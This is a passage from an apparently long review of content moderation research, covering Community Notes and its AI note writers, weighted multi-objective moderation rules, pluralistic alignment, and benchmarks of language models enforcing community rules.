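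Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps. A measure of how cleanly they split fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 percent, so contributors criticised each other more often, but their criticism followed the division between camps less closely. Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors adapted to a rule that rewards agreement across camps. A banner had told them about the change.

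The paper's title claims more than the study's design can show. Everyone switched to the new rule at once, so there was no comparison group, and the number of contributors was also growing. The positions of contributors active in both periods also became less polarised, so newcomers cannot explain all of the change, but events outside the platform might. The evidence that notes improved is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.155).

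### AI writers and Meta's version

X began letting AI accounts write Community Notes in September 2025, and human raters still decide which notes appear. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of all notes between then and March 2026. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI-written notes and 8.9 percent of the human-written ones.

The AI share then grew quickly. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a single system, X's own Community Writer, produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed ones in June 2026. The total number of notes displayed each day, human and AI, was 86 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier. Only humans had proposed notes on 30 percent of the posts with a displayed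 note.

X had not made clear that it ran the most productive AI accounts. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts using the Community Writer wrote 55 percent of the notes rated helpful in September, and argues that X has taken back much of the power it meant to give users. X has published the Community Writer's code, and raters can still reject its notes, but under any voting rule, choosing what people vote on also gives X power.

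The Community Writer makes that choice partly by predicting which posts will end up with a displayed note. It considers only 17 percent of the posts in the largest feed of candidates. This filter reduces the share of posts with a successful human-written note that the feed covers from 73 percent to 56 percent. It saves volunteers' time, since 29 percent of ratings on Community Writer notes go to notes that X displays, compared with 17 percent for the top human writers. It could also steer the system away from divisive posts, where agreement is least likely.

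In 2025, Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version of Community Notes. Meta reports more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes, and says that over 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that contributors average only 0.036 published notes each, and that readers can learn little from the totals about whether the notes work.

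For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the November midterms. About a quarter were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta used to exempt from fact-checking, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context. Meta does not publish the ratings or the rejected notes, so outsiders cannot run the kinds of tests researchers have run on X.

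In September 2026, Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. If the tests go well, it plans to publish notes there and move away from professional fact-checking, according to a statement quoted in Hutchinson's *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (2026). The Oversight Board wants Meta to keep both. It warned that notes alone are not a sufficient replacement for fact-checking and may lead to real-world harm (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

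### Capture, silence and small groups

Bridging makes it harder for one side to take over. If 80 of a platform's 100 raters belong to one camp, that camp can win every majority vote, but under the two-group rule it also needs at least 11 of the other 20. Coordinated raters can still influence the outcome, particularly if they hide which side they are on. The notes that pass also seem to be good. Miller and colleagues cite studies that found that 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared.

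Requiring agreement leaves posts without notes where the groups disagree most. Before the 2026 midterms, the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1 percent of the false election claims it identified on X (EconoTimes, *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged*, 2026). NewsGuard chose the claims, and the figure doesn't separate notes that raters blocked from notes that nobody wrote or rated. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a clearer case. Influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and both humans and AI systems proposed notes, but none passed.

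A note may fail to appear because too few people rated it or because opposed groups of raters did not agree on it. More raters or a lower threshold can help when there are too few ratings. When the groups disagree, bridging is working as its designers intended, and a platform that still wants a correction to appear needs another authority to issue it. This is a good reason to keep professional fact-checkers alongside notes, even though some users distrust them.

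Small groups are vulnerable in two ways. The first is a lack of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8 percent of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9 percent of all notes. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 percent, so the problem was too few ratings, rather than how the rule treated them.

Second, a group gets a veto only if the system treats it as a side. Group B can block any decision in the running example because the rule names it. Community Notes names no groups and instead places raters along the disagreement that best explains their ratings. If the people whom a slur targets make up 2 percent of raters and are spread across the political spectrum, their objections will barely lower a note's score. Even a named group can only block decisions, so when posts stay up by default, group B cannot get an attack on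 its own members removed unless a majority of group A agrees.

Bridging suits notes better than removals. A note adds information without silencing anyone, so waiting for broad agreement does limited harm, although false claims spread in the meantime. Waiting for agreement before removing a post leaves the targets of abuse exposed, and removing posts unless both sides agree to keep them would let either side silence the other. A platform could still use bridging for borderline posts, as long as it handles credible threats under a rule that no group can veto.

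## Weighing several objectives at once

The methods described so far combine people's verdicts on a post. A platform can also start from what each action would achieve. In a multi-objective decision, every action gets a score for each aim, and the scores stay separate until a stated rule combines them. Suppose a platform wants to protect the people a slur targets and also preserve the writer's expression. Its policy staff score three actions from 0 to 10 on each aim.

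| | Protection | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 10 |
| Label | 4 | 5 |
| Remove | 10 | 0 |

The label scores only 5 for expression because a warning puts some readers off and marks the writer as an offender.

### Rules for combining the scores

An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses this standard definition to choose a model's settings, and voting theorists apply the same idea with voters in place of aims. All three actions are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another gains on one aim and loses on the other. A clumsier label that scored 3 for protection and 5 for expression would not be Pareto-optimal, because the ordinary label is at least as good on both aims and better on at least one.

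A platform needs a further rule to pick one of the three actions. With a weighted sum, it multiplies each action's scores by weights, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Under strict priority, it picks the action that scores best on the most important aim and uses the other aims only to break ties. Under a hard constraint, it discards every action that falls below a minimum on one aim, then picks the remaining action that scores best on the other. Under max-min, it picks the action whose worst score is highest.

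| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, more weight on protection | Remove |
| Weighted sum, more weight on expression | Leave |
| Strict priority for protection | Remove |
| Strict priority for expression | Leave |
| Most expression, with protection of at least 4 | Label |
| Most expression, with protection of at least 5 | Remove |
| Max-min | Label |

Under strict priority, a platform would give up all of the writer's expression for slightly more protection, which is hard to defend for a reclaimed slur. A hard constraint suits credible threats, where a platform may hold that no amount of expression justifies the danger. But the outcome can depend on exactly where the platform sets the minimum, as the rows for 4 and 5 show.

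Platforms already use weighted sums, whether or not they call them that. The removal threshold given earlier, *r*/(*r* + *k*), comes from adding two kinds of harm, each weighted by its probability.

### Why no weights choose the label

Let *w* be the weight on protection and 1 − *w* the weight on expression. The totals are:

- leave: 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 10*w*
- label: 4*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − *w*
- remove: 10*w*

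The label beats leaving the post alone only if 5 − *w* > 10 − 10*w*, which means *w* > 5/9, or about 0.56. It beats removal only if 5 − *w* > 10*w*, which means *w* < 5/11, or about 0.45. No weight meets both conditions. With equal weights, the label gets 4.5 and the other two actions get 5 each.

Labelling scores worse than a mixture of the two extremes. If the platform left half of such posts up and removed the other half, it would average 5 for protection and 5 for expression. Labelling them all would also score 5 for expression, but only 4 for protection. Someone who cares only about averages over thousands of posts therefore has a real argument against the label. But the mixture would treat identical posts differently, which is the main objection to removing posts by lot.

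The result also depends on the scores. If a label gave 6 points of protection instead of 4, a weighted sum would choose it for any *w* between 5/11 and 5/9. Finding out how well labels protect people could therefore matter more than arguing about weights.

Engineers often look for good compromises by trying many weights. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) trained a language model to make *New York Times* articles more engaging without making them more polarising. The publisher sets the weights on the two aims, and the researchers suggest trying many sets to approximate the whole range of Pareto-optimal models. With the three actions above, the same search would find "leave" and "remove" but never "label", so executives who saw only its results would not know that a compromise existed.

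### Estimating weights from people's choices

Weights could come from the public. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a case at random to estimate how much each one changes people's choices. In late 2021, 2,564 Americans each judged 16 invented cases, four on each of four topics. The cases varied who was posting, their party, their number of followers, how false the posts were, whether the person had offended before and what harm followed. Respondents decided whether to remove the posts and what to do about the account.

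On every topic, most respondents wanted the posts removed, from 58 percent for climate change denial to 71 percent for Holocaust denial. Three features had the largest effects, shown here in percentage points.

| Change in the case | Removing posts | Suspending account |
|---|---|---|
| From climate change denial to Holocaust denial | +13 | +16 |
| From no harm to severe harm | +9 | +19 |
| From first offence to repeat offence | +4 | +17 |

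A platform could not simply use these numbers as weights. Severe harm counted more than twice as much as a repeat offence in decisions about posts, but only slightly more in decisions about accounts. The effect of harm also depends on the examples the researchers chose. In the election cases, severe harm was a violent demonstration with five deaths. Medium harm was a peaceful demonstration, and it made no difference to removals. Respondents also knew what harm had followed, whereas a platform usually has to guess.

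Participants in the experiment could not choose a label for posts, so the results don't show how many would have preferred one. When asked about accounts, they could choose a warning, and between 31 and 37 percent did, depending on the topic.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people about single decisions confuses means with ends. They instead asked people to compare the overall results of different policies for allocating donor hearts, on aims such as survival after a transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity. Estimating how much weight a person gave each aim took about 40 questions.

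A platform could do the same by asking users to choose between wrongly removing 1,000 posts a day while missing 5,000 abusive ones, and wrongly removing 3,000 while missing 2,000. Someone who finds these equally bad thinks that 2,000 extra wrongful removals are as bad as 3,000 extra missed posts, so one wrongful removal is 1.5 times as bad as one missed post. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 0.6.

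This method assumes that people's preferences fit a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues make this assumption partly because they prove that, without some such restriction, finding the best outcome for even two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of aims. The assumption held up reasonably well in their study, where language models that read people's written explanations predicted their choices no better than the weights did. Nobody has shown that it holds for moderation, where some people may want to avoid sacrificing either value completely.

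### Letting users set their own weights

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that reorders a person's feed on X by the values its posts express. It uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition and achievement. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value. Users give each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and the system sorts the posts by their weighted sums.

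Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 4 − 1 = 3. A post that scores 5 for caring and 6 for achievement gets 5 − 3 = 2 and appears lower, even though it expresses more caring. The researchers considered ranking the values in strict order instead, but decided against it because Schwartz holds that trade-offs among all of a person's values represent that person better.

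Two experiments tested whether people could recognise the results in their own feeds. In the first, 141 people compared their usual feed with one reordered by a single value that mattered to them, and identified the reordered feed 76 percent of the time. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight were right 73 percent of the time, and those who changed more than one were right 62 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. If people often fail to recognise the effects of weights they set minutes earlier, a platform should not assume that users who approve a published set of weights understand its effects.

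These were single sessions with American users rather than a deployment, and users may recognise a feed without preferring it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed weights cannot express preferences that depend on combinations of values. This would be a serious limitation in moderation, where someone might weight expression heavily when a group reclaims a slur but lightly when outsiders use it.

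Personal weights also avoid the hardest part of moderation, which is deciding what to remove for everyone. Two users with different values can each have their own feed, but neither can read a post once the platform removes it.

### Moderation as an optimisation problem

Some researchers treat the design of a moderation system as a search for the best balance between aims. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, study users who exaggerate their posts to follow a harmful trend. They represent each post as a point in space. In a one-dimensional version, a user who starts with a post at *x* and publishes it at *z* gets a payoff of

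*z* − *c*(*z* − *x*)²,

where the first term is the attention gained from following the trend and *c* reflects how much the user dislikes distorting the original message. The payoff is highest at *z* = *x* + 1/(2*c*). A user with *x* = 0 and *c* = 0.5 would therefore publish at 1. If a filter blocks everything beyond 0.4, the user stops at 0.4 instead. The researchers measure distortion as the squared distance from the original post, so it falls from 1 to 0.16.

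The platform aims to reduce total distortion as much as possible while staying within a hard limit on how many users' preferred posts it may block. These aims conflict directly because a filter reduces distortion only for users whose preferred posts it would block, and every one of those users counts towards the limit. A platform that allows itself 50 blocks can therefore reduce distortion for at most 50 users.

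Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best filter is NP-hard, even when the filter is just a weighted score with a cut-off, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. The best filters have many posts near their boundary, and the number of possible boundaries to check grows very quickly. This result matters for designing a filter over many features at once, but a platform choosing among three actions for one post, or a hundred thresholds for one classifier, can compare them all.

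As a workaround, the researchers replace the limit with a penalty for blocking posts and raise the penalty until the filter blocks few enough. The software then minimises a weighted sum, but the weight is only a tool for meeting the limit. The platform makes its value judgment when it sets that limit. In theory, raising the penalty can never reduce distortion further, but in tests on artificial data for 500 users, the reduction first grew and then shrank as the penalty rose. The approximate method therefore probably missed better filters when the penalty was low.

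Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, move from a single filter to a whole platform. Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with systems like thermostats, which measure a quantity and act to keep it near a target. Their simulated moderator tracks how much harmful content there is, how much people post and how much engagement posts receive. For each post, it can do nothing, warn the user, demote the post, remove it or ban the user. It tries to minimise the sum, over the three quantities, of

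*w*((*s* − *t*)/*t*)²,

where *s* is the current level, *t* the target and *w* the weight. If harmfulness is 20 percent above its target, activity is 10 percent below and engagement is on target, equal weights of 1 give a loss of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

Each simulation had 10,000 users and ran for 100 steps. The table compares three simple strategies with the best control method under ordinary conditions.

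| Strategy | Loss from harmfulness | Loss from activity and engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.462 | 0 | 0.462 |
| Remove posts above a fixed threshold | 0 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Match each action to the post's severity | 0 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Best control method | 0.007 | 0.054 | 0.061 |

The best method allowed slightly too much harmful content in return for much more activity and engagement. It also did best in a simulation of a temporary surge in harmful posts.

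Removing posts above a fixed threshold led to a higher loss than not moderating at all, but this result depends on value judgments built into the loss. If harmfulness had a weight of 1.5 instead of 1, the unmoderated platform's loss would be 0.693, and removal would have the lower loss. Tessa and colleagues also set the targets for activity and engagement at the unmoderated platform's levels, so every abusive post the moderator removes counts as lost activity.

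Their moderator incurs a penalty for disproportionate actions, such as banning someone for a mild insult, but large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh it. The best method sometimes chose disproportionate actions. The researchers also describe, but do not test, a version with a strict limit on the moderation budget. A platform that adopted both the penalty and the limit could never exceed its budget, but it could treat individual users unfairly if the gains elsewhere were large enough. Many users would prefer the reverse, with proportionality as the strict limit.

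The simulation bases users' reactions to each action on studies of real platforms, but its moderator knows the probabilities of those reactions in advance, which no real platform does. Neither this method nor the strategic filter has run on a live platform. Weighted sums are common in the software that ranks feeds, but evidence is lacking on using them openly to choose moderation actions. Tessa and colleagues want moderation research to account for competing objectives more explicitly, and say their framework cannot determine what platforms ought to optimise.

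### Whether weights need a common scale

A weighted sum requires a constant exchange rate between values. With equal weights, one point of protection is always worth one point of expression, whatever the post and however little expression is left to lose. Berlin rejected this kind of general rule, and his claim that values have no common measure seems to rule out weighted sums. The scores don't have to be in the same unit, however, since staff who scored protection out of 100 instead of 10 could divide its weight by ten and get the same choices.

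Even when the scores are on similar scales, someone still has to decide how bad a deviation in one is compared with a deviation in another. Tessa and colleagues divide each of their three quantities by its target, which stops the one with the largest numbers from dominating. With equal weights, a 10 percent shortfall in activity then counts exactly as much as a 10 percent excess of harmfulness.

Max-min needs a common scale too, because it compares a 4 for protection with a 5 for expression. Suppose staff decide that the people a slur targets are already fairly safe on the platform, and add 6 points to every action's protection score. The worst scores are now 6 for leaving the post, 5 for labelling it and 0 for removing it, so leaving it is now the max-min choice. A weighted sum would rank the actions as before, because their totals all rise by the same amount.

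The other rules require weaker assumptions. Strict priority and Pareto optimality require only a ranking of the options on each aim, and a hard constraint requires a minimum on one aim's own scale. Defenders of multi-objective methods can therefore reply that a pluralist can accept a Pareto set (all the Pareto-optimal options), because it excludes only options that are worse than another on some aim and better on none, and does not rank those that remain.

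The reply is sound, but a Pareto set may not narrow the choice at all. It excludes none of the three actions in the example, and it excludes fewer options as the number of aims grows. If the aims are unrelated, the chance that one option beats another on all *k* of them is 1/2^*k*, which is one in four for two aims and about one in 500,000 for Schwartz's 19 values.

Someone must still choose among the options. *Scalable Fair Influence Blocking Maximization via Approximately Monotonic Submodular Optimization* (2026) trades off how well a network intervention blocks harmful influence against how fair it is, and leaves the final choice to "external requirements and deployment contexts". That is reasonable for researchers, but on a platform the choice usually falls to the same staff who defined the scores.

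Picking an option does not prove that the values share a scale. Kozyreva and colleagues call free expression and public health "incommensurate", but their respondents still chose between them. If staff choose removal over leaving a post up, an observer can say that they acted as if protection had at least half the weight, but this doesn't show how they made the choice. If they choose the label, no weights describe the choice, but they may still have a good reason for it, such as refusing to give up either value entirely. A pluralist can therefore use weights for routine posts, as a summary of earlier judgments, and override them when they give a result that careful judges reject.

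### Disagreement about the weights

A person deciding alone still faces a trade-off between protection and expression. When many people decide, they may also disagree about the weights, and a table of scores does not show that disagreement. Suppose that in the running example, the six raters who would keep the post give protection a weight of 0.45, and the four who would remove it give it 0.7. The average is 0.55, so a weighted sum removes the post even though most raters would keep it. Averaging weights is therefore an aggregation rule, and a platform has to defend it like any other.

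Averages can also hide what people care about. Kozyreva and colleagues found that 47 percent of respondents put free expression ahead of stopping disinformation. These respondents were less likely to remove posts from accounts with many followers, while the others were more likely to. The two effects largely cancelled out, so follower count seemed to matter little overall. A platform that based its weights on the whole sample would largely ignore follower count, even though it mattered to both groups.

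The weights also differed by party. Among Republicans, 64 percent put free expression first, while 66 percent of Democrats put stopping disinformation first. Yet most features of the cases changed the two parties' decisions by similar amounts, much as Solomon and colleagues found for hate speech. As in the survey by Appel and colleagues, the gap between the parties remained among respondents with accurate beliefs about the topic, though this comparison is only correlational.

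People can also disagree about the scores. If one rater gives a label 4 for protection and another gives it 6, a study of how targets and other readers react to labels could bring them closer together. Such a study won't help if they agree on every score but weight the aims differently. A platform that asks only for each rater's preferred action cannot tell these disagreements apart. It could instead ask raters to score each action and then say how much of one aim they would give up for the other. The platform would then know where it needs research to narrow differences in scores and where it needs a fair procedure to settle differences in weights.

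## Pluralistic alignment and rules that vary by community

People who weigh protection and expression differently can use separate spaces without having to agree on one balance between them, because a platform can let each space follow its own rules and use software to enforce them. Researchers study this as part of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values instead of aiming for an average of those values.

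### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
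- Steerable pluralism: the model adopts a viewpoint that someone specifies, and its answer follows from that viewpoint.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

For the running example, an Overton answer would explain that some people would keep the post because a group should be free to use its own words, while others would remove it because strangers may find the word threatening. This could help a human reviewer, but the platform would still have to decide whether to keep the post. Sorensen and colleagues warn that presenting several views can create false balance and suggest stating how much support each one has.

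A distributional model would remove the post 40 percent of the time, which is removal by lot and has the same drawbacks. Distributional models are better suited to estimating how people would divide, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that even an accurate total can hide large errors. Suppose a model predicts that half of group A and nobody in group B would remove the post. Its overall estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40 percent, which is correct, although the true shares are 25 percent in group A and 100 percent in group B.

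A steerable model needs a viewpoint to follow, and in moderation a community's rules can supply one. The model should keep the birthday message if the rules let members of the group use the word with each other, and remove it if the rules ban the word for everyone. Steerable pluralism fits moderation best where communities have separate spaces, because every post gets a definite decision and neither community has to follow the other's rules.

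Separate rules can also satisfy more people. If one rule covers all ten raters and keeps the post, the four who wanted it removed are overruled. If each group has its own community and follows its own majority, group A keeps such posts and group B removes them, so only the two raters in group A who wanted removal are overruled. If every rater had a personal rule, nobody would be overruled. But this count assumes that each rater cares only about what appears in her own space.

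Researchers disagree about whether personal rules count as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies them as steerable pluralism because the model adopts one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat them as a separate subject because predicting what one person wants does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

### How a language model applies written rules

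A conventional classifier learns one standard from its training labels, and changing that standard usually means collecting new labels. A language model can read the rules along with each post:

1. Software puts the community's description, its rules, the comment and usually the surrounding conversation into a prompt.
2. The prompt asks which rule, if any, the comment breaks.
3. The model answers, sometimes after working through its reasons.
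4. A program extracts the answer, and the platform acts on it or passes it to a moderator.

A community can change its rules by editing the policy text it gives the model, and the amount of text affects how well the model moderates. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Models that received only short definitions of each kind of harm flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts they flagged. With the full policy of about 3,000 words, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, compared with 0.22 for the system Bluesky was using. Annotators judged only 27 of those posts unsafe, so the exact scores are uncertain. Giving the model past decisions instead of the written policy worked almost as well (0.59) but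 cost about three times as much.

Even a detailed policy leaves room for interpretation. When the model Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. A community that adopts one of these models also adopts its way of reading the rules, perhaps without knowing it. Checking only the verdicts may not reveal the difference. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on organisations' decisions and found that, in one field, the models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

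### PluRule's test of local rules

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can enforce the rules of many communities. The benchmark contains 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 subreddits, covering 2,885 rules and nine languages. It pairs each violation with a comment that no moderator objected to, taken from the same discussion. For each comment, the model sees a list of all the subreddit's rules plus "No rules broken" and must pick one option. A program that always picked "No rules broken" would score 50 percent.

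GPT-5.2, with high reasoning effort, scored about 58 percent. It scored 69 percent on civility rules and 63 percent on self-promotion, but only 47 percent on rules about evidence, 44 percent on relevance and 43 percent on low-effort comments. Including the conversation, the original post and any images along with the comment raised its score by less than three points.

GPT-5.2's overall score is only slightly above the 50 percent baseline, but that baseline catches no violations. GPT-5.2 named the exact rule for 43 percent of the violating comments. A random guess would be right only about 12 percent of the time, because the subreddits in the data had 7.5 rules on average.

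GPT-5.2 also wrongly flagged 27 percent of the compliant comments, which would be a bigger problem on a real forum, where most comments break no rules. If 50 of 1,000 comments broke a rule, a model with these error rates would catch about 21 violations and wrongly flag about 259 compliant comments. Such a model might still be useful for suggesting rules to a moderator, but it could not be trusted to remove comments by itself.

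Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models have learned universal standards and struggle with local ones. Civility and self-promotion rules are the most widespread, which fits this explanation, but across all types of rule, accuracy was only weakly related to how widespread a rule was, and the relationship was statistically significant for only one model. Another explanation is that an insult is visible in the comment, while judging effort or relevance requires knowing what the community has already discussed and what it tolerates. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) reports a related weakness on posts that combine images and text. Models could often find evidence relevant to a policy but had trouble working out how rules interact and whether the evidence was sufficient.

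### Later scores and the value of past decisions

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) reports new results for two models, Jev and Laya, on almost all of the PluRule test set. Both models read text but return a choice with a probability instead of writing an answer. Jev performed better. In some tests, it also received up to five similar comments from the same subreddit, with the moderators' decisions.

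| | Overall score | Violations matched to the right rule | Compliant comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, full context | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| Jev, rules only | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

The 58.3 percent in the last row is the highest score either paper reports on this test set, but it is not really progress, because Jev cleared most comments and missed nearly three-quarters of the violations. It did so because, with past decisions only, it could choose only "No rules broken" or a rule that one of the retrieved comments had violated. About 40 percent of the test pairs came from subreddits with no earlier case to retrieve, so "No rules broken" was the only option for them.

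The second and third Jev rows are a better comparison, because the model could choose from all the rules in both. Giving it past decisions raised its overall score by about five points. In the six communities with the most data, the score rose from 53 to 65 percent, and the share of violations that Jev matched to the right rule rose from 37 to 62 percent. Written rules apparently leave out much of what moderators know, and moderators' past decisions supply some of it. Those decisions can also pass on earlier mistakes and biases.

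Neither paper tested the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, so a current model might do considerably better than 58 percent.

### How much of the failure comes from the labels

PluRule's correct answers come from replies in which moderators told a user which rule a comment had broken. Software matched the text of each reply to one of the subreddit's rules, and a language model checked the match. Three of the researchers then labelled 100 replies by hand, and the software's label was right for 96. If that rate holds across the dataset, wrong matches can explain only about 4 points of GPT-5.2's 57-point shortfall on violating comments.

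The check did not test whether the moderator's rule was the only defensible answer. In one example, a commenter on r/santamonica tells another user "You must work for Dell" and calls a businessman a "right wing a-hole". The benchmark's correct answer is the subreddit's rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others, which the benchmark counted as a failure, although a moderator could reasonably have removed the comment for either reason.

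Kachwala and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5.2 noticed a violation but named a different rule. A test by Mazzoni and Failla on another dataset shows how large this effect can be. Given Facebook's 41 hate speech policies, Jev flagged 98 percent of the violating sentences but named the right policy for only 28 percent. (It also flagged many sentences that broke no policy.)

Some of the "compliant" comments may have broken a rule, because a comment counted as compliant if no moderator had replied to it, and moderators miss some violations. The researchers also favoured comments with low vote scores, which may include more of these missed violations. They left out comments that moderators had removed, so the violations in the benchmark are probably milder and harder to recognise than usual.

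Timing is another source of error, because the comments date from 2005 to early 2023 but the rules are from November 2025. An old comment may therefore appear to break a rule that its community adopted years later. Rules can also be hard to tell apart. Three people sorted subreddit rules into 12 categories for *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a study of how these rules changed between 2011 and 2023, and agreed with a kappa of only about 0.65.

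Still, past decisions helped Jev a lot, so the labels are not mostly noise. Part of its gain may come from learning which rule moderators usually cite when several apply, which matters for the benchmark but less for deciding whether to remove a comment. To measure how much the labels distort the scores, researchers could ask several moderators from each community to rejudge the same sample and name every rule that applies.

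### Recognising what a community values

Communities also differ in what they want to see more of. For *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Half had vote scores in the top 5 percent for their subreddit, and the other half came from the bottom 70 percent. Models had to tell which group each comment belonged to.

| Method | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Assume less toxic comments are more valued | 0.45 |
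| Best prompted language model (GPT-4o) | 0.62 |
| Classifier trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| Separate classifier for each community | 0.74 |

Without special prompting, language models rejected over 80 percent of the comments that communities valued. Goyal and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, witty or profane comments as low effort or unprofessional, and missed in-jokes in gaming communities. A moderation system with the same tendencies would probably also misjudge a friendly message that contains a reclaimed slur.

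The researchers conclude that recognising local values requires training on each community's data. Their results are much better evidence for training than for giving each community its own model. A single classifier trained on all 15 communities did almost as well as 15 separate ones, so most of its advantage over GPT-4o came from learning how Reddit users vote in general. Votes are also an imperfect measure of what a community values, because early comments get more attention and people copy earlier voters. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models are well behind current ones.

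### Filters for individual users

Even a community with its own rules has members who disagree with them. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) addresses this with DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes posts for one viewer and leaves them as they are for everyone else. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh began by interviewing 12 people who found ordinary posts distressing, including a woman who had recently had a miscarriage and could not bear pregnancy announcements, and a man recovering from binge eating who wanted to see his friends' photos without the food. No platform would ban such posts, and blocking the friends who shared them would cut off people the users wanted to keep in touch with.

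Users tell DIY-MOD in their own words what they want to avoid. When a post in their Reddit feed matches, a language model predicts which changes would suit that person and post. DIY-MOD can blur or cover part of an image, remove or replace an object, repaint a scene in an impressionist style, or rewrite text. It typically produces three versions and scores them on how natural they look, how well they preserve the meaning and how safe the user is likely to feel. It subtracts points from versions that trivialise a serious subject. The user sees the highest-scoring version, marked as altered, and can click to see the original.

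Fifteen people tried the extension on their own feeds for about an hour each and said it gave them more control. Twelve of them later compared pairs of altered posts and preferred the software's first choice to one of its next-best options 63 percent of the time for images and 79 percent for text. Blurring often backfired because it made people curious. Participants preferred changes that gave them enough information to stop thinking about the subject.

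MIDAS's *Personalizing Content Moderation Through Pluralism*, a University of Michigan account of the project, adds that participants began following people and reading content they had previously avoided. If this lasts, it is an advantage over blocking, but the sessions were too short to tell whether it does. There were also few participants, and some saw no matching posts while browsing.

These changes affect writers too. If a reader's software replaced the slur in the birthday message with "friend", it would erase the solidarity the writer meant to express. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh recognise this conflict between the writer's voice and the reader's control, but do not say when a change becomes a distortion.

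Other filters use a user's past judgments to learn what to hide. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, which stores a threshold for each of ten aspects of a post, such as insult or violence. A language model acting as a manager consults up to three "experts", which are calls to the same model prompted to reason like a sociologist, a linguist or a psychologist. If their answers conflict, another call imitates the user, and a final call decides whether to hide the post.

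The thresholds move with the user's feedback. If a user hides a post whose score *s* on some aspect is below her threshold *t*, the new threshold is

(1 − *α*)*t* + *αs*,

where *α* falls from 0.3 for a new user to 0.1 after 100 ratings. Suppose that, at her twentieth rating, a user with an insult threshold of 0.6 hides a post that scores 0.3. At that point *α* is 0.26, so her threshold drops to 0.74 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.3 = 0.52, and the filter becomes stricter about insults.

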